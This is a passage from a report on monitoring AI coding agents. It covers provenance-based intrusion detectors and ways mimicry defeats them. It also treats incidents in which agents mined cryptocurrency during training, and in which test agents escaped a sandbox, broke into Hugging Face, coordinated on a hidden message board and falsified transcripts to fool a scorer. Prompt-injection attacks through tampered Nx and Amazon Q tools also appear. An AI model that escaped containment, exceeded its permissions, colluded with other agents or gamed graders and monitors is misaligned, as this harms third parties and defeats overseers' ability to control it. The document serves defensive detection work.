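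A process tree shows only which program started which. A provenance graph also includes files and network connections, and records each interaction as a link. If a hijacked agent stole `deploy.key`, the graph would link the file to the agent's process, and the process to the outside address. Detectors that use these graphs usually learn from a period of harmless activity and then flag activity that differs from it.

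*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argued that analysing such graphs "fundamentally strengthens detection robustness", because they cover the whole system however an attacker gets in. Thomas Pasquier, who co-wrote that paper, has since become more critical. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), Bilot and Pasquier write that today's systems are "nowhere near ready for real-world use", despite claims of near-perfect detection. Their main complaint is that a single alert can cover tens of thousands of items, while the attacks in the usual test data involve between 41 and 123.

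Mimicry works against these detectors too. *ProvAgent* (2026) notes that earlier research found three of them, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, highly vulnerable to it. Two newer designs did better:

- *ProvAgent* describes a detector that learns what each kind of program normally does. Its performance stayed stable when the researchers applied a published mimicry method to one dataset. Borrowed behaviour that doesn't suit the program makes this detector more suspicious.
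- Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, trained a detector on altered copies of its data so that it would learn to ignore such changes. Its AUROC fell by less than 10 per cent under five types of manipulation.

Both results are encouraging, but in both cases the researchers used methods based on earlier studies, so neither shows what would happen if an attacker studied the new detector and designed a disguise to evade it.

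### Simple models that do as well

Complex detectors may not be learning much from the graph. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems and compared them with a small neural network called Velox. Velox takes the names, command lines and addresses at the two ends of a link and predicts what kind of interaction the link records. If the prediction is poor, it treats the interaction as suspicious. Velox matched the best results on five of seven datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had staged attacks on test machines.

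Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tried something simpler still. Their allowlist flags any process whose program name or location did not appear in the training data. They compared it with four learned detectors, including Velox and their own model, Theseus, using the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *r*:

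F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*).

| DARPA dataset | Allowlist, F1 | Best learned detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist scored highest on every dataset, though most of its scores were poor. Even on Theia, where it found about 60 per cent of the attack processes, more than four in five of its alerts were false. Theia has the most complete records of the four datasets, and a lower alert threshold raised Theseus's F1 there to 0.623, well above its score in the table. At that threshold it also raised fewer false alarms than the allowlist. Guerra and colleagues found the threshold by trying several on the test data, so a company could not have known in advance to use it.

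A detector with a low F1 can still be useful, because one correct alert can be enough to start an investigation. On Cadets, Velox found well under 1 per cent of the attack processes, but about 88 per cent of its alerts were correct.

The success of such simple methods is a bad sign for robustness, because they rely on names and locations, which are among the easiest things for an attacker to change. Aly, Mansour and Youssef (2025), in *OCR-APT*, call these features fragile for this reason and leave them out of their detector. Guerra and colleagues do not recommend the allowlist as a defence by itself, since an attacker who uses programs already on the machine would get past it.

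### What a high score can hide

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, checked the released code of nine provenance detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 0.938 on Cadets, but only 7 of its 994 alarms were for items on its own attack list. The scoring method also counted alarms as correct if they were for items within two links of a listed one.

The code for four of the nine detectors used the test labels to choose which version of the model to keep or where to set the threshold. Moon and colleagues measured the effect on two of the four, Velox and Orthrus, with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding some part of every attack with few false alerts. When they kept the last version of each model instead of the one that did best on the test, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. Velox's score on Theia fell from 0.755 to 0.423.

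Choosing a model this way lets the detector adapt to the attacks. Outside a test the order is often reversed, because an attacker can study a detector that is already on the market. Suppose there are several ways to steal a key, and a detector catches way *i* with probability *r*ᵢ. If a tester uses way *i* in a share *w*ᵢ of the test attacks, then

measured recall = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ,

recall against an attacker who knows the detector's weak points = the smallest *r*ᵢ.

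A detector that always catches nine of ten equally common attack methods and never catches the tenth has a measured recall of 90 per cent, but its recall is zero against an attacker who knows which method it misses. Few attackers know that much, so zero is a worst case, but a buyer can't tell from the measured recall how much lower the worst case is.

MITRE's exercises measure the first kind of recall. According to Shen and colleagues, MITRE picks one or two known groups for each round, reconstructs their typical attacks and runs the steps against every product. This compares products fairly on realistic attacks. But the attacks don't change in response to what a product catches, and according to the trade publication TechSpective (2025), the process has at times encouraged "teaching to the test".

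Vendors' summaries can make the results look even better. Sophos advertises 100 per cent detection in the 2025 round, but the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run, according to a footnote. Shen and colleagues report that in earlier rounds this label marked alerts that appeared only after ad hoc changes to a product's settings. Such a score shows what a product can detect after someone has adjusted it, but a company facing a new attack may not get the chance to make those adjustments.

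Failures can also go unreported. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* names the nine products that earned certification and none that did not.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that evasion takes work and that an attacker has to succeed at every step. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* makes an early version of this argument. Every set of intrusion data it examined contained many short sequences that never occur in normal use, and an attacker would have to hide all of them.

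The result from the company network can be read in the same way. Suppose an attack has five steps, each covered by a different rule, and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of being able to evade each rule. The attacker could then evade all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Real rules are less independent, and coverage is thinner. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 84 of the 329 ATT&CK techniques in Sigma's collection had only one rule each, so a company that relies on Sigma alone has no backup rule for those techniques.

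Combining different kinds of detector helps more than adding rules of the same kind, because a disguise that evades one detector may make the attack easier for another to detect. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five provenance detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. In one real attack, intruders used disguised commands to mine cryptocurrency on more than 2,000 cloud machines. Four of the detectors did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.64. The fifth, NodLink, found 86 per cent of the malicious processes, because such disguised commands were so rare on the machine. It also wrongly flagged 18.5 per cent of the harmless processes, nearly 40,000 of them.

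In the other attack, the stealing began before anyone installed a detector, so the detectors learned from data that included the theft. NodLink still did well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but the other four scored between 0.42 and 0.54, about as good as guessing.

Many attackers may not bother with mimicry. Xiao and colleagues found no mimicry of the kind described in published research in their customers' data, although they did find intruders hiding in other ways. This is weak evidence that mimicry is rare, because they found the attacks by investigating alerts from a rule-based system, and a successful mimic might not have triggered one.

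### When the normal range is already wide

Imitating an ordinary program takes an attacker effort because such programs do a limited number of things. A hijacked coding agent needs much less disguise, since it already reads files, runs shells and contacts new addresses for its user. *ProvAgent*'s defence would probably be much less effective here, because very little behaviour is unusual for a program that does whatever its user asks.

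Xiao and colleagues report a similar result. When they trained the five detectors on a clean Windows test machine and staged an attack there, the average AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.60 when they trained the detectors on a real user's machine and tested them on the same attack. They explain that the attack stood out less because the user's normal activity also included downloads and network connections. That may not account for the whole drop, because the detectors were also tested on a machine they had never seen. One detector, NodLink, improved slightly. Still, a machine running a busy coding agent would probably have an even wider range of normal activity than that user's.

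A wide range of harmless activity also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Velox and several similar detectors raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest score from *N* harmless examples. Moon and colleagues point out that if later harmless activity follows the same pattern, each new item has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of raising a false alarm. An agent's activity may change pattern with the next request, which would make false alarms more common than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues saw something like this on a machine whose activity kept changing, where three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23 per cent of items. Adding strange but harmless agent sessions to the examples would reduce false alarms, but a single very high score among them would raise the threshold for everything, including attacks.

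Orthrus makes the opposite trade-off. It flagged less than 1 per cent of harmless items on the changing machine, but it missed nearly all the malicious items in the two real attacks, finding an average of 9 of about 31,700 in one and none of 16 in the other.

The argument that many attackers don't adapt is also weaker for agents. A hijacked agent might respond to a block by trying another method, as Codex did when it switched download tools, and this could help even an attacker who hadn't planned for obstacles.

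Nobody knows how much all this matters in practice. DARPA's datasets date from 2018 and 2020, before coding agents existed, and MITRE's exercises imitate human groups. There appears to be no public test of how well a provenance detector works on machines where coding agents are busy, none in which an attacker could revise a hijacking after seeing which attempts an endpoint product caught, and none of endpoint products against a misaligned agent that tries to avoid detection.

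Some newer tools use a language model to investigate suspicious parts of a provenance graph, which gives an attacker another possible target. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, and their security analysis assumes that nobody manipulates the model. They also reviewed reports that another tool, OCR-APT, produced with a language model, and found routine system monitoring described as an intruder's reconnaissance. Their tool gives the model a record of normal activity on the machine, which would be harder to compile where a coding agent is busy.

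## What gave hijacked and misaligned agents away in real incidents?

A few companies have described agents going wrong on their own systems, and most explain what alerted them and how investigators traced the problem to an agent. Unlike staged attacks, these incidents can show who notices when an agent goes wrong unexpectedly.

### Mining traffic from training servers

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained an AI model called ROME to work as an agent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a security incident during training.

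Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, the researchers compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

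The agent had diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, opened a tunnel to an outside address, though none of its tasks called for either. The tunnel could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming connections.

Matching times would have been weak evidence by itself, because an agent in training runs code so often that some of it will coincide with almost any alert. The logs of the agent's actions made the case much stronger. In the Huntress case, where analysts matched logs in the same way, the miner belonged to human intruders, not Codex. Mining traffic looks much the same whether an agent or a human started it, so the alert alone could not have shown which was responsible.

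The firewall's alert was still useful because a training server has no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency. The alert supports Hernández and Lo Prete's advice to define what should not happen and detect it. It is weaker support for endpoint products because the firewall monitored network traffic, not the programs running on each server. The researchers give no dates or alert counts, so it is unclear how long the agent had been mining before anyone noticed.

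### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

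No outsider was steering the agents, so they were misaligned, not hijacked. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

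METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Such influence makes the distinction between misaligned and hijacked agents less clear, although every agent involved belonged to OpenAI.

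### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the company's anomaly-detection system, which uses a language model to sort security telemetry. Several signals together exposed the intrusion.

The system connected those signals late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of a longer account from 27 July, reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but their severity did not rise as it should have, so nobody had the whole picture at the time. Most of the intrusion also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this had not happened before.

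According to OpenAI's records, the agents first got Hugging Face's servers to leak secrets at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off network access. The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert and dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 recovered actions. This number overstates the activity that Hugging Face's own sensors could have detected, because the count begins on 9 July, two days before the agents got in. noze's daily figures put about 4,900 of the actions on 9 and 10 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence mainly from logs the agents had left on an outside computer they used as a base. It retrieved those logs while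 stopping the attack, then matched them to its own records.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents kept trying alternatives until something worked. Codex did the same on a far smaller scale when a rule blocked its download tool.

Some of the evidence in Hugging Face's logs was also hard to read because the agents had encoded their traffic. According to noze, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found. The agents passed commands and results through reputable public web services, so checking addresses against a list of suspicious ones would not have helped much.

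### An agent without an owner

By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It mentioned thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes. It seems to have reached this conclusion by analysing the logs, not from the original alert. Thousands of rapid actions show that an attack is automated, but an ordinary script can produce them too.

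The agents came from a developer's internal test, but Hugging Face did not know whose they were. It suggested that the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a downloadable model that had none. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face had considered an internal test, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because a request to explain a malicious command looks similar from either, much as detectors have trouble telling a hijacked agent from a working one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines.

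### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing, three of them before the break-in. The table follows the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
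| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agent activity had knocked out a shared software server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, then rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

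The alert on 27 June is the most informative because detection worked. The tool detected the scan, and the responders correctly traced it to agents in a test, two weeks before agents in a later run broke into Hugging Face. The responders also found that the agents were using the server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One plausible reason is that the scan looked harmless, since a test of hacking ability can be expected to set off hacking alerts. If so, the responders knew which program was responsible but misjudged whether its behaviour was allowed.

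The delay on 19 July also allowed more damage. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. About an hour later, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. These agents could do a lot of damage in an afternoon, a response time that might be adequate against a person working by hand.

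OpenAI did not learn from any of these alerts that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software server.

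OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Identifying them had taken evidence from both companies.

### Where accounts of OpenAI's detection differ

OpenAI's first public statement can suggest that the company itself discovered the attack. After describing the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had detected the activity before Hugging Face did.

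The technical report gives the opposite order for the attack on Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and concerned OpenAI's own systems. The earlier statement is defensible because OpenAI did find misbehaviour on its own network without help, but it doesn't mean OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face first.

Accounts also differ on what prompted the early July investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, says it was an outage. The technical report mentions an alert from OpenAI's monitoring systems on 5 July, but the server had already failed late on 4 July. The report's timeline says responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service. So the agents were discovered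 mainly because they broke a service that other people used.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a video of the talk. It leaves out the late May sighting and the 27 June alert, and it dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. After OpenAI published that report on 26 August, Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

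The alert of 27 June reached on-call responders, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, may be right that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Better sensors would not have fixed the decision to let the test continue.

There is little independent evidence on any of this. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's own detection and response, and CrowdStrike, which helped validate the findings, was working for OpenAI. Still, the technical report discloses several failures that embarrass the company, which makes its chronology more believable than if it had claimed that everything worked.

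OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it has since deployed, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than a successful detection, because OpenAI made the assessment already knowing what had happened. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Under a new rule that addresses the June mistake more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

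### How common the misbehaviour was

The earlier calculations assumed that one agent session in 10,000 was hijacked. Misbehaviour was much more common in OpenAI's test. METR says the company launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. If the total was between 20,000 and 100,000, between 1.2 and 6 per cent of the agents used it.

Suppose that 3 per cent of agents misbehave, and that a detector has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, as in the earlier example. Then

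precision = (0.9 × 0.03) / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97) ≈ 74 per cent.

About three quarters of the hypothetical detector's alerts would be correct, so false alarms would not be a serious obstacle. However, real alerts would have come in clusters, because the agents influenced one another. Still, the calculation shows that monitoring can be much easier where misbehaviour is common.

OpenAI's test setting encouraged agents to use the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use it. A company could therefore watch long runs on apparently impossible tasks more closely.

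Misbehaviour may be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the software and instructions that normally surround the models in ChatGPT. If the 3 per cent in the example fell a hundredfold, to 0.03 per cent, the same detector's precision would drop to about 3 per cent. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, not use of the message board.

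### Logs that agents can alter

Investigators of ROME, the Huntress case and the Hugging Face intrusion relied on logs of the agents' actions. That works only if the logs are accurate, and OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found an answer.

METR reports that the agents developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if they refer to different copies of the records, but neither organization says whether they do.

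This is a good reason to keep endpoint telemetry even when an agent writes its own detailed logs. A sensor that gets its events from the operating system would record the command that ran, whatever the transcript showed, and an investigator could compare the two. The sensor also needs protection, since an agent with full control of a machine may be able to interfere with it.

The incident does not show how well monitoring would work against an agent determined to avoid it. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Their attempts at concealment mainly targeted the automated scorer, and the agents discussed these attempts openly in their written reasoning.

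### Two attacks through coding tools

The best-known attacks on coding agents have involved tampered software. In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, on the npm package registry. When a developer installed one, it looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q agent on the machine, started the agent with permission prompts switched off, and instructed it to search for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets.

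According to the Nx maintainers' timeline, a GitHub user reported the problem about two hours after the first malicious version appeared, and npm removed the affected versions a little over two hours after that. No endpoint product is known to have detected the attack before the user did. The user's report was about a malicious package, not a hijacked agent.

An endpoint rule might have caught part of this attack. One of the rules that Hernández and Lo Prete later published detects an agent starting with its safety controls off, but it would also fire whenever one of the many developers who choose to run agents this way did so. The parent process might have been a better clue, because a package installer has little reason to start a coding agent.

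The other attack, in July 2025, targeted Amazon's Q extension for the code editor VS Code. An outsider added an instruction telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon unknowingly released the altered version to customers. Amazon withdrew it about six days later, after outside security researchers reported the change. Amazon said an error in the added code had prevented it from running.

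This attempted hijacking left no destructive behaviour for an endpoint sensor to record, so someone had to find it by examining the code or hearing about the change. Behavioural detection could have helped only after the instruction had started to work, and by then some of the user's files might already have been lost.

### The incidents compared

The table below includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of incidents were noticed. It probably also overrepresents agents that damaged a service, attacked another company or made obvious network connections. An agent that quietly copied a few files for an outsider would be less likely to appear.

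The table omits an unknown number of cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. Some agents escaped from tests, some fabricated results and others did things their users did not want. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

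The delays also have different starting points. For OpenAI's internal incident, the delay runs from the first message on the board to the late May sighting. For Hugging Face, it runs from the first leaked secrets to the probable day of detection. For Nx and Amazon Q, it runs from the release of the tampered software.

| Incident | What the agents did | Who or what noticed first | Approximate delay | Did the first warning identify an agent as the cause? |
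|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Mined cryptocurrency and opened a tunnel | A cloud firewall | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's agents on its own network | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Copied private data and code | Hugging Face's anomaly-detection system | Two days | Apparently not |
| Nx | Searched for secrets on an attacker's instructions | A user | Two hours | No, it concerned the package |
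| Amazon Q | Nothing, because the added code failed | Outside researchers | Six days | No, it concerned the extension's code |

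## Do detectors that also read the agent's prompts do better?

In the ROME, Huntress and Hugging Face cases, investigators needed logs of the agents' actions to work out what had happened. Some newer detectors collect such logs routinely and use them to raise alerts.

Detectors that also read the agent's prompts have done well in several published tests. It is less clear how much the prompts contribute, because developers have rarely tested the same detector with and without them.

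### What the extra records contain

An endpoint sensor records program starts, file activity and connections. An agent's own records can add four things:

- the user's request;
- the agent's stated reasoning, which is text the model writes about what it plans to do and why;
- the agent's tool calls, with their exact contents;
- the results of those calls, such as the text of a web page, where an injected instruction may appear.

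Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a detection system built at Uber and give an example of what these records can reveal. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent then reads the user's login keys for other machines and sends a web request. An endpoint sensor might record a file read and a connection, both of which are common in an agent's work. The user's request shows that neither is related to summarising a ticket.

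### From laptop to analyst at Uber

ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. A session passes through up to four stages.

1. A sensor on each laptop reads the files in which three coding agents, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, store their sessions. It links each request to the reasoning, tool calls and results that followed, and also lists the tool servers and software packages on the machine. It runs once an hour and takes about 0.2 seconds.
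2. A language model quickly screens every session. Its instructions are to dismiss only what is clearly harmless and to pass on anything doubtful.
3. A second language model reviews the doubtful sessions more slowly. It can look up the source code of a tool that the agent used, a reference on known attack techniques, and the company's security policies. It decides which of these to consult in each case.
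4. Analysts examine the sessions that the system sends to their review queue.

Access to source code matters because a tool may not do what its name or description suggests. For example, an agent might call a tool described as a text formatter whose code also copies the text to an outside server. Neither the request nor the tool call would show the copying.

Uber also has a program that looks for weaknesses before deployment. It generates variants of known attacks, runs them in isolation, and adds the most useful findings to the attack reference that the second model uses.

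The researchers considered a simpler design that would intercept traffic between agents, models and tools, but rejected it because it would miss some context and require changes to the agent programs.

### Tests against other agent detectors

Li and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, ADR-Bench. Its 302 tasks use 133 tool servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. The 42 malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques, including prompt injection and tampered tools, and some involve only a breach of company policy. The researchers also used 93 tasks from AgentDojo, 38 of which contain injected instructions.

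ADR was compared with three detectors made for agents. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines fixed rules with a model that classifies prompts. GuardAgent checks an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares behaviour with 301 learned attack patterns and refers uncertain cases to a language model.

| Detector | ADR-Bench attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo false alarms, of 55 |
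|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best overall on both benchmarks, but a count of zero false alarms does not mean a rate of zero. If ADR wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 260 is

(1 − *f*)²⁶⁰.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 1.15 per cent, so the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.15 per cent. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would produce at least 115 false alarms daily, and nearly all alerts would be false if hijackings were rare. On AgentDojo, the measured false-alarm rate was 5.5 per cent.

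The benchmark may also favour ADR. The same team built both, and the attack reference that ADR consults follows the same list of techniques as the benchmark. GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks by varying existing ones, which may make them more alike than real work. However, the researchers say they used the same fixed prompts on this benchmark and on AgentDojo, which other people created.

ADR's recall varied greatly by type of attack. It caught all nine attacks that tried to get around security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the low figure is plausible because abuse of permissions includes exploiting access the agent already has, which can look much like ordinary work.

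The screening stage dismissed some attacks that the slower second model would have caught. When the researchers sent every task straight to the second model, recall rose from 67 to about 80 per cent, with two false alarms. The average cost rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents a task, and the average time from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds.

They also removed the three sources of background information one at a time. Without the tools' source code, recall fell to 57 per cent and, judging by the reported scores, false alarms rose from zero to five. Without the attack reference, recall fell to about 59 per cent. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference.

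The tests of ADR did not remove the user's request or the agent's reasoning, so they don't isolate how much that information helps. The comparison with three rival detectors doesn't isolate this either, because those detectors also analyse prompts or agent behaviour. The tests support the claim that ADR makes better use of an agent's records than those three detectors do. No standard EDR product was tested, so the results don't show that ADR would beat one that never receives those records.

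### Ten months of alerts

Uber has run ADR for more than ten months, on over 7,200 machines. Li and colleagues report how analysts classified the alerts that reached them:

| Analysts' verdict | Share of alerts | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| True | 34% | Exposed credentials |
| Real but harmless | 17% | Uber's own security testers |
| False | 49% | Long, complicated sessions, such as analysis of large codebases |

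If the benign triggers in the middle group count as false, about two thirds of the alerts were false, compared with at least 98.8 per cent at Carbon Black.

Some of that large apparent improvement may come from a difference in what the two systems were looking for. ADR's most common true alert was for a password or other secret that someone had accidentally shared outside the company's network. Li and colleagues say that leaks of secrets and data are relatively frequent, while other attacks are extremely rare, so a higher base rate may explain much of ADR's precision.

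The researchers don't give the number of alerts at Uber or estimate how many incidents ADR missed there, so its false-positive rate and recall in use are unknown. They also don't describe ADR catching a real hijacking there. Their evidence on hijacking outside the benchmarks is that ADR detected an internal hacking exercise and a re-enactment of a published attack in which a Jira ticket contained hidden instructions to steal credentials.

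ADR is also slow because it collects data hourly. By the time an alert appeared, the exposed credentials had often left the company, and Uber could only replace them. There were also too many of these alerts to review by hand.

Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches Cursor or Claude Code. It looks for text with the format of a known type of credential, or with the high randomness typical of a secret key, and can block the prompt. It doesn't use a language model. Of the 212 different strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2 per cent. The researchers do not report how many credentials it missed.

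This is the clearest case of prompt access helping, because the prompt contained the secret. An endpoint sensor would at best have recorded an encrypted connection to the usual model service. But the check would do little against most hijackings. Li and colleagues say simple checks fail when a detector has to understand what a tool does or why the agent used it.

Collecting prompts creates a privacy risk. People may paste customer records, unpublished plans or passwords into a conversation with an agent, which makes stored prompts a target for theft. Uber keeps its records for 13 months, but it removes secrets from them where it can, encrypts the data in transit and allows only security staff to read it. Legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment.

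### Stopping an action before it runs

Uber's credential check uses a hook in the agent's loop, and Microsoft has built similar protection into Defender. Microsoft says Defender runs checks when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool, and after the tool returns a result.

Suppose an agent fetches a project's documentation, and the page contains hidden instructions to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender can detect the instructions in the tool's response and stop the agent before anything leaves the machine. A conventional sensor could react only when the agent opened the file or made the connection.

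Defender can block what it detects, or it can run in audit mode, which raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to check how accurate the detections are. A company can then count false alarms on its own work before they interrupt anyone. Audit mode reveals less about recall, the share of attacks that Defender detects, because a missed injection produces no alert. To measure recall, a company would have to stage attacks.

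In June 2026 the feature was in preview and, according to Microsoft's *Configure AI agent runtime protection*, available only on Windows machines that receive test versions of Defender's updates. Microsoft said Defender could discover more than 20 kinds of agent on company machines, but the new protection covered only two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of the protection for agents on Windows. Microsoft's description of the feature includes no error rates, so it can't yet be compared with ADR or with ordinary endpoint rules.

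Some coding agents also have their own checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one that replaces most permission prompts:

1. Claude Code automatically allows actions on a fixed list, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder.
2. For anything else, a classifier based on a language model makes a quick decision to allow or block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
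3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. After a block, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block.

A separate detector scans the results of tool calls for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

The second look cuts the share of harmless tool calls blocked from 8.5 per cent, with the quick decision alone, to 0.4 per cent. But the full process also misses more dangerous actions. In a small set of real ones, it missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the quick decision alone.

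### How often the built-in checks fail

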